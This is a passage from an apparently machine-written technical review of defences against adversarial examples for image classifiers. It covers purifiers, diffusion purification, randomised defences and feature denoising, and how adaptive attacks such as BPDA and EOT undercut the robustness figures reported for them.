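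Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet without access to its randomly chosen autoencoder. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for perturbations that worked against all of them at once, and tested the results on a MagNet they had not used in the search. On MNIST, 99% of these targeted attacks succeeded, with a mean $L_2$ distortion of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, all of them succeeded, with a mean distortion of 0.45, compared with 0.30. Choosing the autoencoder at random gives little protection because the alternatives share the same weaknesses.

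They also attacked a similar system, APE-GAN, and found that its "restored" images were further from the originals (5.8 on average) than the adversarial images were (4.3), so the preprocessor had amplified the perturbation. A learned denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can target it as well as the classifier.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a model that assigns each image a probability, pixel by pixel. It looks for the most probable image within a small distance of the input and classifies that image instead. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, roughly 8/255. They had dismissed an attack on the complete system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. *Obfuscated Gradients* attacked the complete system with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially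 trained classifier did not make that classifier more robust.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$ that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image. To classify $x$, it searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ most like $x$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead. In the designers' white-box test on MNIST, an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeded on only 30% of inputs against the weakest model and under 5% against the strongest. This only shows that the attack was too weak, as does the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported at a perturbation budget of 0.7.

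*Obfuscated Gradients* tested the idea of projection separately from Defense-GAN's implementation of it. For every image, an attack that searched over $z$ directly found a misclassified digit that the generator can produce, at 1.46 times the distortion needed without a defence. A perfect projection would return these digits unchanged, so the surface of plausible images itself contains adversarial examples, at least for this generator and classifier. The actual Defense-GAN did better than a perfect one would have, because its search is imprecise and shifts even images already on the surface, which disrupts the attack. Under BPDA, 55% of digits survived $L_2$ distortions of up to about 4, which is fairly large for MNIST. Defense-GAN therefore held up much better than PixelDefend, but for a reason its designers had not intended. Nobody had shown it to be effective on CIFAR-10.

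### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to undo noise. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures in many small steps and the network learns to reverse each step. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), applies an existing model of this kind to a possibly attacked image $x'$. It first adds noise up to a chosen step $t^*$:

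$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{a}\; x' + \sqrt{1-a}\; z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $z$ is a fresh random value for every pixel and $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ grows. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels what comes out. (Denoisers also serve in randomised smoothing, where the added noise supports a proof.)

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim describe the trade-off in choosing how much noise to add to an image. Too little leaves the perturbation in place. Adding more makes attacked and clean images harder to tell apart, so the model is likely to produce similar pictures from both, but too much erases what the image showed.

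Noise can be much larger than the attacker's change to each value and still not erase the attack on a given image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per value and the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, about one eighth as much. The attacker's changes are coordinated, so over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image they can add up to an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, whereas the noise along that direction is typically only 0.25. Someone who knew the perturbation could still tell the noisy attacked image from the noisy original almost every time. The defence therefore relies on the denoiser to rebuild an ordinary picture without the attacker's pattern.

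Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and celebrity faces, using several classifier designs. They reported that it clearly outperformed earlier purifiers and adversarial training, including against AutoAttack (a standard bundle of attacks) and against BPDA averaged over the random noise. Their main result on CIFAR-10 was a robust accuracy of 71.29% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Unlike PixelDefend's designers, they tried to compute the gradient of the whole system.

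Lee and Kim's evaluation procedure lowered the figure to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024), which builds on their work and proposes a competing purifier, lowered it to 45.83% with a stronger adaptive attack. A competitor has an interest in reporting a low number for DiffPure, but this matters less here than it would for a claim of robustness, because a successful attack can be checked image by image.

Most of the difficulty is in computing the gradient. DiffPure's original version runs dozens of denoising steps, each a full pass through a large network, and ordinary differentiation has to store the intermediate values from every step. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), just five steps of a 2-gigabyte model can take up to 25 gigabytes of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method,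 which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The method is exact in theory, but it depends on a numerical solver that can perform badly, as *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) explains. Lee and Kim instead took gradients from a surrogate, an approximate version of the purification process that takes fewer resources to differentiate.

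*DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier automated attacks to memory demands, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over the many purification steps. Its own attack computes the gradient one segment of the purification process at a time, which keeps memory use constant. It also adds a loss based on how well the process reconstructs the image, to counter vanishing gradients. *VideoPure* (2025), which extends purification to video, notes that computing the gradient in segments takes extra time.

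Randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs. The purifier draws new noise on every run, so the gradient from a single run depends partly on that run's noise, and the attacker has to average over several runs. Averaging 20 runs reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5. An attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per step would pass each image through the purifier, forwards and backwards, 4,000 times.

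Testing a diffusion purifier can take a great deal of computation. One experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025), which trained a network to imitate a purifier as a substitute for BPDA and attacked 100 images, took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A later attack used a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps, which allowed exact gradients. It succeeded, but took two high-end GPUs two days for a batch of 64 images, or about 1.5 GPU-hours per image. Testers are therefore tempted to use fewer images, noise draws and attack steps. Using fewer images makes the result less precise, while using fewer noise draws or attack steps makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients* had already argued that such a computing limit should not count in a defence's favour, because a network is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

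*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that earlier work overestimated the gains from diffusion purification, and repeats the concern that randomness masks gradients. DiffPure's accuracy under attack did not collapse as PixelDefend's did. At 45.83%, it is close to the 47% that *Obfuscated Gradients* measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network at nearly the same perturbation budget. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and attacks differ, and both numbers are upper bounds. DiffPure's number is less trustworthy because it has dropped each time someone improved the attack. The evidence suggests that diffusion purification provides some robustness without retraining the classifier, but it no longer supports a large lead over adversarial training.

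### Newer purifiers and the cost of running them

Several groups have tried to ease the trade-off between too much noise and too little. In one approach, called guidance, the input image steers the denoising. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), this lets the designer add enough noise to remove the perturbation while keeping the result similar to the input. But the steering image is the attacked one, so it may reintroduce the perturbation. MimicDiffusion tries to reduce that risk by imitating the path the denoising would have taken from a clean input. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) argues that guided methods still lack basic evaluation and recommended settings, so their reported gains are hard to compare with DiffPure's corrected figure.

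*Purify++* (2023) combines a better diffusion model with more efficient simulation and tighter control of the randomness, and claims the best results on several benchmarks. The frequency-domain purifier of 2025 retains parts of the input's frequency spectrum while denoising the rest, and *NADD* (2026) proposes amplifying the noise. How much weight any of these results deserves depends on whether the defence was tested with an attack at least as strong as the one that brought DiffPure down to 45.83%. If a purifier beats DiffPure under the surrogate gradients of 2023, part of its margin may be due to the choice of attack.

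Running time has been the other obstacle. Feature squeezing adds almost none, but DiffPure's delay grows in proportion to the amount of noise it has to remove, and Nie and colleagues considered the method unsuitable for real-time use. They also warned that DiffPure cannot handle colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) cut purification time to 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image, however much noise the defender adds. The researchers reported that, under an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, robust accuracy rose from 16.6% to 34.1% for ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, and by about 5 to 9 percentage points for five others. Their model is deterministic, so a tester has no random draws to average over. Because it is so fast, attacking it also takes much less computing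 than attacking DiffPure, and other researchers can check these figures without thousands of hours of computer time.

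## Does randomness at test time protect a network?

An attacker tunes a perturbation to one function. If that function changes at random with each use, the attacker has to submit an image without knowing which version will classify it. Kerckhoffs' principle also allows the defender to keep the random numbers secret, like a key. The defences in this section rely on the randomness itself, unlike diffusion purifiers, which also need a denoiser.

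### Where the randomness enters

In *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) sort randomised defences by whether the random component is in the input, the hidden layers or the weights.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known input defence. It resizes a 299×299-pixel ImageNet image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame of zeros. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The network needs no retraining, and four networks still correctly classified 97% to 99% of the clean images they had classified correctly without the defence.

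Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, works on the hidden layers of a trained network. It sets a random subset of each layer's values to zero, tends to keep the large ones, and scales up the survivors to compensate. Random self-ensemble, by Liu and colleagues, instead adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image), during training as well as in use, and combines the predictions from several draws. More noise makes the network more robust but less accurate, and Li, Cheng and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as non-negligible. (PixelDP also adds noise inside the network, but in order to obtain a certificate.)

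In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Adv-BNN, also by Liu and colleagues, trains such a network on adversarial examples so that it learns weight distributions that resist them. Ren and colleagues report that it was significantly more robust than random self-ensemble and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. They classify it as a Bayesian defence, whereas Li, Cheng and colleagues classify it as randomisation. Because Adv-BNN combines adversarial training with random weights, the effect of the randomness can be judged only by comparing its accuracy under attack with that of ordinary adversarial training, and only if the attack took the random weights into account.

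### What noise does to a chosen perturbation

According to Ren and colleagues, the intuition behind all of these defences is that deep networks are always robust to random perturbations, so a defence should turn adversarial effects into random ones. "Always" is too strong, since heavy noise cut the accuracy of Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier to 51%. The argument also has a gap, because adding noise to an attacked image does not remove the attacker's perturbation.

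Random noise does little to protect the linear cat classifier, for example. An attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers its score from 0.9 to about −0.06. Suppose the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value, about three times the attacker's budget. The noise mostly cancels out, typically moving the score by only 0.055 in either direction, so the classifier gets the cat right about one time in eight. If the attack had pushed the score a little further below zero, the noise would hardly ever have brought it back above zero.

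Randomness can help the defender more with deep networks, because a perturbation tuned to one position of the image may not work in another. Xie and colleagues tested this with 330×330-pixel images, which fit into a 331×331-pixel frame in only four positions. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against three positions at once, then tested the perturbed images in the fourth. Inception-v3, one of their networks, classified 70.2% of the images correctly in the fourth position, compared with 0.8% in the targeted positions.

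Part of this fragility comes from the choice of attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool keep the perturbation small, so they tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance can undo them. Randomly changing the brightness alone raised accuracy against DeepFool from 0% to 79.4%. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget, and its images kept much more of their effect when moved to the fourth position. With a budget of 10/255, accuracy was 34.5% in the targeted positions and 38.8% in the new one.

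### Averaging over the random draws

The standard answer to a randomised defence is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for a different purpose. They wanted adversarial objects that would fool a classifier from many camera angles. Let $t$ be a random transformation, such as a rotation or a resizing. Instead of raising the loss on one version of the image, the attacker raises the average loss over all versions:

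$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x')), y)\big].$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from $k$ random draws:

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x')), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{x'} L(f(t_i(x')), y).$$

Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40%. An attacker who looks at one draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging 11 draws reduces this to about 25%, and averaging 101 draws to about 2%. An iterative attack also takes fresh draws at every step, so some of the remaining errors cancel across steps.

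Athalye and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images and put each through 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. It also labelled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. The researchers noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so randomness does hinder the attacker somewhat.

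### Two defences that fell to zero

Xie and colleagues had considered an attacker who takes every pattern into account and called this "computationally impossible", because there were 12,528 of them. They settled for attackers who prepared for none, one or 21. The accuracy of Inception-v3 with the defence, in per cent, was:

| Patterns the attacker prepared for | Carlini and Wagner's attack | FGSM, budget 10/255 |
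|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 52.4 |
| One | 97.4 | 51.8 |
| 21 fixed patterns | 62.9 | 32.8 |

The last row should have raised doubts about the defence, since preparing for less than 0.2% of the patterns already did considerable damage. An attacker can estimate an average from a sample of the patterns. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied EOT to the same type of network and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though its budget of 0.031 was smaller than the one used to measure the 32.8%. The network gave every image the label the attacker had chosen. The test favoured the defence, because it counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

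Activation pruning's designers had used an even weaker test, a single gradient step computed from a single random draw. *Obfuscated Gradients* averaged ten draws per step, fixed a numerical fault that made gradients explode, and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. When an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the example ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger budget was "below 10%".

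Ren and colleagues cite both results as 0% accuracy at 8/255. The figures are right, except that they round 0.031 to 8/255 and the result for activation pruning depends on the counting rule. They wrongly credit the paper that introduced EOT for the numbers, which come from *Obfuscated Gradients*. They also say that the attack on resizing and padding averaged 30 versions of each image, a detail missing from that paper's text.

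Resizing and padding had done very well against attackers with less knowledge. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defence competition, according to the competition's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. Ren and colleagues classify the competition as black-box, so this result is compatible with the defence failing completely against EOT.

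Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, found the same pattern in three other defences that randomise the input. All three helped against black-box and grey-box attackers and failed against white-box ones using EOT or BPDA. Adding more randomness forced the white-box attacks to use more steps or larger perturbations. They suggest that randomised classifiers may be safe when an attacker has to work in real time or within a tight limit on distortion. That is plausible, but any protection that depends on a time limit would weaken if the attacker had a faster computer.

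### Can a random classifier beat every fixed one?

Randomness may still help in principle, despite these failures. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier as one that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels. A deterministic classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one label, so the best randomised classifier is at least as good as the best deterministic one. Researchers disagree about whether it can be strictly better.

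Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that randomness at test time can protect a network. They treat the problem as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation for every image. The attacker incurs a penalty either for each image altered or for how far it is moved. They prove that this game has no equilibrium if both sides play deterministically. Once the attacker has pushed images across the boundary between two classes, the defender gains by relabelling the strip where they landed, and the attacker then gains by changing the attack. They also claim that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

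Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They argue that with two classes, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well. Suppose the classes are "cat" and "truck". Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers "cat", and let a deterministic rule answer "cat" whenever $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $a$. For a given cat picture, let $m$ be the lowest value of $p$ that the attacker can reach within the budget. The randomised classifier then errs with probability $1-m$. The deterministic rule errs if $a \ge m$, which is true for a share $1-m$ of all thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for trucks. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic rules therefore have the same error rate as the randomised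 classifier, so at least one of them is as good or better.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that 60% of the pictures are cats and the rest are trucks. Networks A and B are always right on clean pictures, and the attacker can fool either of them on any picture, but never both at once.

- Network A alone, or B alone, has 0% accuracy under attack.
- Tossing a coin to choose between them gives 50%, because the attacker has to guess which one will be used.
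- Answering "truck" only if both networks do gives 60%. Every cat survives, since at least one network still recognises it, and every truck is lost.

The coin toss does better than either network alone, but no better than the fixed rule that combines them. Now suppose the attacker incurs a penalty of 0.6 errors for each picture he alters. Against the coin toss, altering a picture gains him only half an error on average, so he stops attacking and accuracy rises to 100%. Against the fixed rule, each altered truck gains him a full error, so he keeps attacking and accuracy stays at 60%. Randomness helps here because the attacker incurs the full penalty for each alteration but has only a partial chance of causing an error.

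So the two sides differ over whether the attacker is penalised for perturbations and which deterministic classifiers are allowed in the comparison. The standard threat model allows any change within the budget without penalty, which favours the deterministic side. However, a proof that a good deterministic classifier exists doesn't provide one, and the argument above covers only two classes.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a more practical way to remove the randomness. The defender draws a list of random seeds once, keeps it, and classifies every input by majority vote over those seeds. With enough seeds, this deterministic classifier has a worst-case loss closely related to that of the randomised one. The number of seeds required grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. If the attacker can choose any CIFAR-10 image within 8/255 of the original,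 there are up to $17^{3072}$ options, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700.

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of networks on CIFAR-10. The mixture had 55% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 53% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 42% and 35% for adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, later argued that adaptive PGD overstates the robustness of such mixtures and presented an attack that succeeds where adaptive PGD fails.

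### An attacker who tries again

The calculations so far give the attacker one attempt per image. Many real attackers can resubmit a rejected file as often as they like. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that this makes randomness a liability. If an adversarial image fools the classifier with probability $q$ on each independent draw, the chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

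$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

A deterministic defence and a randomised one can both have 90% accuracy under attack if the first always fails on the same tenth of the images and the second fails on every image a tenth of the time. After 22 attempts per image, an attacker would have beaten the deterministic defence on only 10% of images, but the randomised one on about 90%.

The security game that Sharad and colleagues use to define robustness excludes an attacker who resubmits the same image. It allows only one adversarial version of each starting image, so that an attacker can't inflate his success rate with trivial variants. This rule makes sense for a deterministic classifier, but for a randomised one it excludes a real attack. A defender can reduce the danger by averaging many random draws before answering, as random self-ensemble does. However, the more draws he averages, the closer the classifier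 comes to being deterministic, and the less unpredictability remains to hinder the attacker.

Repeated draws also complicate testing. Suppose an image fools the network in 90% of draws. Averaged over draws, it counts as 0.9 of a success. If it must fool the network in all ten of ten draws, it succeeds only 35% of the time, but if one draw in ten is enough, it almost always succeeds. Two papers that count successes differently can therefore report very different accuracies for the same defence and attack, so readers need to know which count each paper used.

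Randomness may not even force attackers to use EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most such defences had too little randomness to withstand ordinary PGD. They also describe a trade-off between consistency and robustness. A designer can train the network to give the same answer whichever random transformation it receives, but the more consistent its answers become, the more likely it is that a perturbation that works on one draw will work on the others.

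## Does cleaning the network's internal features help?

A perturbation that is tiny in the image can grow as it passes through the network. Each layer computes its values from weighted sums of many inputs, much as the linear cat classifier computes its score, so small changes that push a sum in the same direction can add up. The perturbation budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the values in later layers, which are called features or activations. Some researchers have therefore tried to clean the features directly, or to judge a cleaned image by the features it produces.

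### How a small perturbation grows

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the growth in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. If $f_l(x)$ is the list of values at layer $l$ for the original image $x$, and $x_p$ is a perturbed version, the relative change at that layer is

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1},$$

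where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values.

They first trained an ordinary denoiser to bring attacked images as close as possible to the originals, pixel by pixel. At a budget of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. On a sample of 30 images, the small remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was close to that of the untreated adversarial images and much larger than the effect of random noise.

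If the network amplified every part of a perturbation equally, removing over 60% of it should have removed a similar share of the effect. The denoiser probably removed mostly the parts that did little harm, although the effect in the network's top layers may also have reached its maximum.

### A denoiser trained on the classifier's features

Liao and colleagues kept the denoiser and changed what it was trained to match. Their high-level representation guided denoiser turns an attacked image into a cleaned image $\hat{x}$, and its training minimises

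$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1.$$

One version uses the last convolutional layer for $l$, and another uses the logits. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse summary and then enlarges it, with side connections that carry fine detail across. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. Because the output is an image, the method could also be classified as input denoising.

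The table gives some of the results as percentages. The attacker computed the first set of attacks on Inception-v3, alone or together with two other networks, and the second on a network not used to train the denoiser.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | First set, 4/255 | First set, 16/255 | Second set, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
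| Adversarially trained network | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Denoiser trained on logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |

The guided denoiser also needed attacked versions of only 30,000 images for training, and it worked on networks and classes it had not been trained on. A denoiser trained for Inception-v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet from 38.4% to 71.7% at 16/255, nearly as much as one trained for that ResNet. Another, trained on 750 of the ImageNet classes, still gave 65.7% accuracy on the other 250.

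The cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser removes some of the attack and also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify.

### First place, then zero

The guided denoiser won the 2017 contest with a score of 0.9532, ahead of random resizing and padding in second place. The winning entry averaged the logits of four networks, each with its own denoiser. Two of those networks had already gone through adversarial training, so the score does not measure the effect of the denoisers alone.

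The contest was also a fairly easy test. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which describes the winning attacks, each attack produced one adversarial version of each of 5,000 images, with a budget between 4/255 and 16/255. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the attackers could not interact with the defences, and that a defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. The winning defence's accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks, a failure that an average can hide.

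Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, later tested the winner against the contest's five best attacks, none of which used knowledge of the winner's weights. An image counted as correct only if the defence classified all five adversarial versions correctly, a stricter rule than the contest's, and the budget was 32/255, twice the contest's maximum. The winner's accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most effective attacks.

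An attacker who knows the weights needs no special technique, because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients and no randomness. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded. Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy at the same budget under attacks they called "white-box".

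The two groups used "white-box" differently. Liao and colleagues gave the attacker access to the classifier but not the denoiser, and conceded in a footnote that such attacks "should be called oblivious attacks". Athalye and Carlini replied that Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak opponent, only to show that some defences fail even against it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits the guided denoiser with better robustness against white-box attacks, which is wrong in the usual sense of the term.

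### A denoising block inside the network

Xie and colleagues moved the cleaning into the classifier. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, grids that record how strongly each filter responds at each position in the image. The maps they looked at were active mainly around the object when the photograph was clean, but also in irrelevant parts of the background when it was adversarial. This evidence is visual. They could not find a good way to compare the amount of noise between networks, because adding a denoising block changes the scale of all the features.

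Their denoising block starts with a filter. The most successful one was the non-local mean, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over the whole map:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} w(x_i, x_j)\, x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of feature values at position $i$, one per map (or "channel"), the sum runs over all positions $j$, and the weight $w$ is larger when the two positions have similar features. In the "Gaussian" version,

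$$w(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}},$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned linear transformations, $d$ is the number of channels, and $C(x)$ is the sum of the weights, so that the weights used in the average add up to 1. This is the same calculation as self-attention in language models. A simpler version uses $x_i^{\top}x_j$ as the weight and divides by the number of positions.

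In a map with 100 positions and one channel, where $\theta$ and $\phi$ leave their inputs unchanged, suppose an attack creates a false activation of 0.8 at one position and the rest are 0. That position has a weight of $e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$ in its own average and the other 99 have a weight of 1 each, so the filter reduces the activation to about 0.015. If instead 50 positions have a value of 0.8 because the object is there, the filter reduces each to about 0.52. But it also raises the 50 empty positions from 0 to 0.4, which blurs the object.

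The rest of the block limits this damage. It passes the filtered features through a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position using learned weights $W$, and a residual connection adds the result to the original features:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i.$$

With $W = 1$, the block outputs 0.815 for the false activation in the example and 1.32 for the real one. In this simple case, the block strengthens features that have support elsewhere in the image more than it erases those without it. With many channels, $W$ can also learn to subtract.

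Xu and colleagues, who used non-local means on images, explain that averaging similar patches cancels noise if the noise has a mean of zero. Adversarial perturbations need not meet that condition. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the denoising blocks and the rest of the network together on adversarial examples, so that the features could adapt to perturbations aimed at the whole system.

### How much does the block contribute?

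The main experiments added four blocks at different depths of ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier. Every network in the table below was adversarially trained with 30-step PGD. The attacker used white-box PGD on ImageNet with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image. Any wrong answer counted as an error. Accuracies are in per cent, and dashes mark settings without a reported figure.

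| Network | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 52.5 | – | 39.2 |
| With four denoising blocks | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| With four blocks, no 1×1 convolution | 52.1 | 36.8 | – |

The blocks therefore added 3.2 points against the short attack and 3.4 against the long one. The paper's abstract compares its 55.7% with 27.9% for the best earlier method, but most of that difference was already present in the network without blocks. (The earlier method also used a different network, so the comparison is only rough.)

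Without the 1×1 convolution, the blocks did slightly worse than no blocks under the 10-step attack. Without the residual connection, training failed. Filtering the features alone is therefore not enough, and the network has to learn how to combine filtered and unfiltered values.

The added blocks also give the network more weights, which could explain the gain. To check, Xie and colleagues trained a "null" version that kept the 1×1 convolution and residual connection but left out the filter. Under white-box attack, every filter they tried, including simple 3×3 mean and median filters, beat the null version. In the five-attack test that the 2017 winner had failed, ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, the null version 44.1% and the non-local blocks 46.4%, so about a third of the 3.3-point gain came without any filtering. The 3×3 filters, however, scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no clear improvement on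 the null version. Adding non-local blocks throughout the network raised the score to 49.5%.

A network of this kind won the 2018 contest, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks under the all-or-nothing rule and a budget of 32/255. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored below 10%. This was a much harder test than the 2017 contest, though still black-box.

The blocks may improve the network's general ability to classify images after adversarial training more than its resistance to attack. They raised its accuracy on clean images from 62.3% to 65.3%, a gain of three points, which is almost the same as under attack. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy rose only from 84% to 85% under the 10-step attack and from 63% to 65% under the 2,000-step attack. The benefit seems specific to adversarial training, because the blocks made no significant difference to clean accuracy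 with ordinary training.

The white-box results are more credible than those for the guided denoiser, because the attacker could differentiate through the blocks and the attack had nearly stopped improving by 2,000 steps. But the attacks were all targeted, so 42.6% is a generous upper bound.

### Sparsifying the activations

Later methods clean features by discarding part of the information in them. In k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor guide for an attacker.

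RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, also records the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, a k-winners-take-all network had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.4% after a longer search that included many restarts of a gradient-free attack. The leaderboard also cites an adaptive attack that reduced another such network to 0.16%, even though that network had been adversarially trained.

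MeanSparse, from 2024, makes a milder change to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. It needs no retraining. For each channel, it takes the average activation $\mu$ and a threshold $T$ based on how much the activations usually vary, and replaces each value $v$ with

$$h(v) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |v-\mu| \le T, \\ v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the average matter little for classifying ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit them. If $\mu = 1$ and $T = 0.1$, a perturbation that moves a value from 1.02 to 1.07 has no effect, because the operator sets both to 1. But a perturbation that moves a value from 1.08 to 1.13 changes the output from 1 to 1.13, so the operator increases the change from 0.05 to 0.13.

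The flat part of $h$ has zero gradient, as rounding does, so testers need BPDA as well as a standard attack. RobustBench reports both tests for three networks, the third on its CIFAR-100 table (small photographs in 100 classes). All figures are percentage accuracies under $L_\infty$ attacks at 8/255.

| Original network | Original, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | Original, best known attack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
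|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.71 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 71.07 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.66 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appears to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The best known attacks on the modified networks combine BPDA with APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size, and they eliminate the gain in all three cases. AutoAttack already includes APGD, so BPDA's substitute gradient probably accounts for most of the difference.

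RobustBench now ranks each modified network below the original. This leaves no good evidence that MeanSparse makes these networks more robust, but the rankings do not prove that it makes them less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds.

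## How does training on adversarial examples work, and how far does it go?

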